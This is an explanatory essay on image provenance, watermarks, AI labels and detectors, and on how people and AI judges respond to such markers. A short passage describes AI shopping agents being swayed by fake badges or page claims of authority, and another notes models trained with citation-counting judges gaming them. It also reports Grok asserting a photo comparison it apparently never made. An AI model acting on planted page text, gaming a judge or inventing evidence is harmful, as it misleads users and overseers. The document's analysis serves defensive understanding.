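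C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the record in an online repository and give the software a way to find it again:

| How the software finds the record | After a platform has resized the picture | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded in the file | Often gone, or no longer matches | The viewer sees no history |
| Invisible watermark containing an identifier | Can still work | A forger copies the watermark to a different picture |
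| Fingerprint computed from the picture's appearance | Can still work | The software finds the record of a merely similar picture |

Recovering a record this way loses part of the hash's protection. The hash will not match either the resized picture or a forgery with a copied watermark, so a mismatch cannot distinguish the two. A thumbnail in the recovered record helps, because the viewer can check whether it shows the same scene. C2PA recommends that people review fingerprint matches themselves. A small but important change, such as a different face in a crowd, could still be hard to see in a thumbnail.

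### Icons drawn into a picture

The Content Credentials icon, a small badge with the letters "CR", indicates that a record is available. Unlike the record, the icon has no cryptographic protection and is just a visible watermark. Anyone can paste it into a picture, and an image model can draw it on request. A model could also learn it by accident from screenshots of pages that display it, much as Stable Diffusion learned Getty's banner.

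Web browsers faced a similar problem with the padlock that indicates a secure connection. Any web page can contain a drawing of a padlock, but the browser's indicator is outside the page, where the page's author cannot change it. A credential icon also needs to be separate from the picture it describes. If an app places its genuine badge on top of the picture, a copy drawn in the same corner looks identical. Google Messages shows the record on a separate screen, where the sender cannot control what appears.

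A forger can also fake an image of a successful check, with a camera model, a date and a green tick, so a screenshot of one is weak evidence. Sony's reports can be shared by web address, which is safer than sharing an image if the reader confirms that the address belongs to Sony. For an ordinary file, it is best to open the original in checking software, preferably software that looks up revoked certificates.

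A genuine icon can also mislead. It indicates that a record exists, and the record may show that an AI tool made the picture, but someone who takes the icon as a seal of approval will conclude that the picture is not AI-made. Conversely, a person could run a real photograph through an AI editor for a trivial correction and then point to the truthful record of AI use to discredit the scene. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* argues that the usefulness of such signals depends on how companies adopt and implement them as well as on the technology. A display that names the signer and separates "captured", "edited with AI" and "generated by AI" would prevent some of these mistakes.

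## How people and automated judges respond to the markers

A Content Credentials icon can mislead viewers who never open the record behind it. Chatbot citations can similarly mislead readers who don't check them, and researchers have measured how often people do.

### Citations in chatbot answers

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got links that a search engine had returned for the text of the answer, while others got links chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

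People trusted answers more when they included citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones, but Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust compared with none.

The effect was small, as the published test statistic implies that the number of citations explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The analysis also appears to treat some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten and some people rate everything generously. If 30% of the variation came from such personal differences, the result would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The claim about random citations is less certain than the first. Answers averaged 7.55 when participants had looked at a random link and 7.73 when there were no citations, a difference that could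 easily be due to chance.

Participants moved the pointer over a citation, which revealed its web address, for only 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10%), though 42% of those who saw citations did so at least once. These figures overstate how much they checked, because an address doesn't show whether the page supports the answer. Participants who looked at an address trusted the answers less. Doubt may have prompted them to look, or an irrelevant address may have caused the doubt.

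An experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues with 308 people gives a more favourable picture of sources. Participants relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it supplied sources, whereas explanations made them rely on the chatbot more. Kim and colleagues tested whether people relied on an answer, while Ding and colleagues asked how much people trusted it. A relevant source can expose a wrong answer to someone who reads it, but for everyone else it only makes the answer look researched, as a random link would.

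### Opening and understanding a provenance record

People usually have to click at least once to see a provenance record, and since few check citations, few will probably check these records. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues, showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock social media feed with details of where pictures and videos came from. The details lowered their trust in deceptive items, but an incomplete or invalid record also lowered their trust in honest ones. That matters because platforms often damage the records of genuine photographs.

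People may not take in a statement of origin even when it is next to the picture. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI-generated image. Only some participants saw a credit or an AI label. Afterwards, participants remembered the picture's origin poorly, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated.

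Participants who believed a picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, and their opinion of the outlet's quality was lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was real. The experiment did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been more likely to suspect its pictures. Labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about which pictures were AI-generated.

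### What a label does to the pictures without one

If a platform labels some AI pictures, users may assume that the rest are real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Each saw twelve posts in random order, six with real news photographs and six with pictures generated or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. For the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether each event had really happened.

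Both labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average rating down to roughly the 39th percentile. Belief in unlabelled pictures rose about a fifth as much, which would move an average rating up to the 52nd percentile. This rise is useful for real photographs, but it also makes unlabelled fakes more believable.

These figures give a rough idea of how many fakes a platform has to label. If it labels a share c of them, the average fall in belief across all fakes is

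0.27c − 0.054(1 − c)

which is positive when c is above one sixth. Labelling fewer than that would make fakes more believable overall, assuming that the effect on unlabelled pictures stayed the same size. It would probably shrink if users seldom saw a label. On the other hand, people who intend to deceive are the least likely to declare their use of AI, so the unlabelled fakes may be the most harmful ones. The participants were also young and well educated, with an average age of 31, and other users may respond differently.

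A larger study, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, supports the finding. Its two experiments with 11,044 people found that labelling some pictures made unlabelled ones seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe or share a political news post, even when its claim was true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,354 people in the US and EU and found that false claims with human-made pictures became more credible when labels were in use. An AI label indicates how a picture was made, but people also use the label, or its absence, to judge whether the accompanying claim is true.

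Labels on text have given less consistent results. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about public policy on more than 1,500 Americans. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, the messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points regardless of whether the label named an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the label. This makes some sense because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, whereas a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it. The Debrief reports that in another experiment, with more than 400 people, AI labels on science posts made false posts more credible and correct ones less credible.

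### Employers and cover letters

Unlike survey participants, employers lose something when they trust the wrong mark. Galdin and Silbert's study of Freelancer.com shows how employers respond when a signal they have paid for becomes easy to produce. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers.

Before language models spread, employers had good reason to read workers' proposals, because the correlation between how well a worker tailored a proposal and the worker's estimated ability was 0.55. Employers would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. Ratings, country and other details visible on the site explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers knew very little about a worker's ability without the proposal.

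By 2024, the average length of the proposals had risen from 89 words to 111, while the median time between opening a job post and applying had fallen from 42 seconds to 26. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without proposals. The most able workers lost most because they tended to have higher costs and could not easily compete on price. Average wages fell by 5% and workers' total gains by 4%, even though workers no longer had to spend time writing proposals. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages outweighed the loss from hiring less able people.

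The actual average winning bid fell by about 4.6%, from $113 to $108, which is close to the simulated fall in wages. This is only weak support for the simulation, because all bids fell by about as much, competition for each job more than doubled, and language models may have changed the work itself.

Employers turned instead to workers' past records on the site, but those records are a poor substitute if visible details explain as little about ability as Galdin and Silbert estimate. Cui and colleagues warn that the loss could be worse in labour markets where employers have fewer other ways to judge workers.

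*Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not bring more interviews, because they mainly improved standard passages, which recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using the models placed more value on good letters written by people. Applicants who write their own letters benefit from this only if recruiters can tell that they did.

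### Language models as judges

Galdin and Silbert could not read millions of proposals, so they had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score them. The model scored each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions, such as whether the worker had understood the task. On a small sample, its scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

Even so, the researchers did not rely on the model alone to detect tailoring. They set a proposal's tailoring scores to zero if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. A judge that is given one proposal at a time cannot detect such reuse, because that takes information from outside the proposal, as checking a reference does.

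Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, added fake references to answers and counted how often this changed which answer a judge preferred. Both people and language models were susceptible. The surface-feature program in Naboulsi's study, which favoured answers with more citations, shows an extreme version of this bias. A model trained with such a judge can score better by adding references, whether or not they exist. It is safer to look up the references first and show the judge only those that exist.

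Badges can influence agents that act for a user. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues had AI shopping agents choose products from a mock online shop. They varied prices, positions and badges at random, so the badges contained no information about the products. The agents still favoured products with the platform's endorsement and avoided those with a "sponsored" tag.

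An agent can reasonably follow an endorsement if the shop awards it honestly. But the agent may read the shop's badge and a seller's imitation the same way, as text or pixels on a page. A statement that a page comes from a bank or a system administrator creates a similar risk, and acting on a false one can do more harm than a bad purchase. The software around the agent should therefore get endorsements directly from their issuers and require separate authorisation for anything that moves money or changes access.

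### Marks that discredit genuine material

A mark of AI origin can make real material seem less reliable than it is. In October 2026, two weeks after Google opened its standalone SynthID detector to everyone, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that Google's tool had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted the images denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

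The cause is unclear from the update alone. The detector may have reported a watermark that was not there. Or an app may have used AI for a small correction and added a genuine watermark without the politician's knowledge, in which case "edited" was right and the denial was an honest mistake. A forged watermark is also possible, but nothing in Full Fact's summary points to one. Testing the original camera file would help. If the detector flags only the posted version, the signal probably entered during editing or processing.

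The phrase "made or edited" makes such cases worse, because it covers both an invented scene and a brightened sky.

A visible AI logo is much easier to misuse. OpenAI's video generator Sora put a moving logo on downloaded clips, and anyone with ordinary editing software can lay a copy of such a logo over real footage without having to fool a detector. Judging by the experiments on labels, viewers would probably believe the footage less, though those experiments mainly tested labels on AI pictures. The best way to rebut a false logo is to produce an earlier or fuller copy of the footage without it.

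Other detectors look for signs of AI in the picture itself instead of a watermark, and they make mistakes on real pictures too. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five of them for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Each tool examined 15 authentic photographs related to the war between the US and Iran:

| Tool | Real photographs called AI-generated | Lightly retouched versions called AI-generated |
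|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% |

The sample is small, and a tool with no errors in 15 tries could still be wrong about one real photograph in six. But because the tools give different results, someone who wants a particular answer can try several and post only the result that fits. If the tools' errors were independent, a person who ran one of these real photographs through all five would have a 55% chance of finding at least one that called it AI-generated.

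### The liar's dividend

Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a liar gains when people know that convincing fakes exist. A politician caught on a real recording can call it fake, without a forged watermark or any technical skill, and some people will believe it. The denial is more persuasive if a detector wrongly flags the recording or somebody else has added a logo to it.

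*The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, reports five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults learned about a scandal involving a politician. The politician regained some support by calling the story misinformation when it was reported in text, but the same claim had little effect when people saw a video of the incident. This suggests that people do not dismiss all evidence as fake just because someone tells them to. But the experiments took place before realistic AI video became common, so they may understate how well a denial would work now.

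A detector's error can support a false claim that a real video is AI-generated. During the Iran war, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café after false rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Users on X dismissed the video with a screenshot in which the detector Hive rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. According to Blachez and colleagues, comparisons with other footage of the café confirmed that the video was authentic, and a filter or light edit that blurred the background had apparently caused the error.

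This case had the same mechanism as the liar's dividend, but it differed from the original sense of the term because Netanyahu wanted people to believe the video and his opponents called it fake. It shows that people use false alarms in this way, but not how many viewers changed their minds. Adena and colleagues found that many readers already take real news photographs for synthetic, which suggests that such claims have a receptive audience.

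### Two pictures of Senator McConnell

In one week in July 2026, a watermark exposed a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell, then could not settle a dispute about a real one. McConnell had gone into hospital on 14 June and had rarely appeared in public since. On 7 July, an X account posted a picture that seemed to show him on life support. The next day, the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web reported that the watermark had survived screenshots on Reddit and X.

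In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, Payne (2026) checked the picture posted on X with OpenAI's tool, which found a SynthID watermark and attributed the image to OpenAI. The watermark's name could have led a reader to attribute the picture to Google's model instead. The watermark made the case much stronger, but Payne also found tubes that merged into each other, distorted monitors, and no credible news report that McConnell was on life support.

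On 12 July, McConnell's office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao. Some social media users said it was AI-generated, and others said it dated from 2023. X's chatbot Grok repeated the second claim and said that details such as the shirt, pose and lighting matched "perfectly". PolitiFact's *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (2026) found no earlier copy of the photograph. The posts that cited Grok did not link to one either, so they again relied on a confident description of a comparison without evidence that anyone had made it.

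Neither Google's checker nor OpenAI's found a watermark in the photograph of McConnell, but a generator that doesn't add these watermarks would have left none, so PolitiFact needed other evidence that the photograph was real. Two forensic experts, Matthew Stamm and Hany Farid, found no sign of AI generation. The newspaper in McConnell's hand matched that day's sports page of *The Washington Post*, which also counts against a 2023 date. Stamm said that distance and the camera's compression normally cause blur like that in the newspaper's print, which users had cited as proof of tampering.

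So the watermark was useful against a hoax but did little to protect a genuine photograph. A valid record signed by the camera would have helped the photograph more, provided the record survived publication and viewers trusted the camera.

### What a positive, a negative and a missing result mean

A positive watermark result is usually far more informative than a negative one. Suppose fact-checkers receive 1,000 fake pictures and 1,000 real ones. Of the fakes, 40% come from generators that add a watermark the detector can read, and 90% of those still have it after people share them. The detector wrongly flags one real picture in 1,000. It then flags 360 fakes and one real picture, so a flagged picture is almost certainly AI-made or AI-edited. The unflagged pictures are 640 fakes and 999 real ones, so a negative result lowers the probability of a fake only from 50% to 39%.

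The same detector's flags are much less reliable where fakes are rare, even though its error rates stay the same. If only 10 of 10,000 pictures on politicians' official accounts are fake, it will flag about 4 fakes and 10 real pictures, so most of its flags will be false. Someone who checks such accounts in bulk should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask for the original file.

| Result | What one can reasonably conclude | What remains open |
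|---|---|---|
| Positive: the detector finds a watermark | A participating AI tool probably made or edited the file | How much it changed, whether the event happened, and whether the watermark is forged or inherited |
| Negative: the detector finds none | The file probably has no readable watermark of the kinds tested | Whether another generator made it, or someone damaged the watermark |
| Missing: nobody ran the check, or it failed | Nothing about the picture | Everything the check was meant to settle |

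A negative result also applies only to the checker that produced it. In a small test in July, eWeek found that Google's chatbot missed a picture made with ChatGPT, while OpenAI's tool missed pictures made with Gemini. OpenAI's tool also missed a screenshot of a ChatGPT picture, though it had recognised the original. Google's newer detector covers several companies, so a negative result from it is more informative. A missing visible logo means even less, because such logos are often easy to remove, as PBS points out.

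People can easily mistake a missing result for a negative one, especially when a chatbot reports it. "No watermark found" may mean that the detector ran and found nothing, or that it never ran. An absent Content Credentials record is similarly ambiguous. Software should display these outcomes differently and name the watermarks it looked for.

Snopes uses SynthID in practically all its stories about fake images but advises against relying on it alone. The most useful additional evidence for a disputed photograph is often another view of the same event from someone unconnected to the first photographer.
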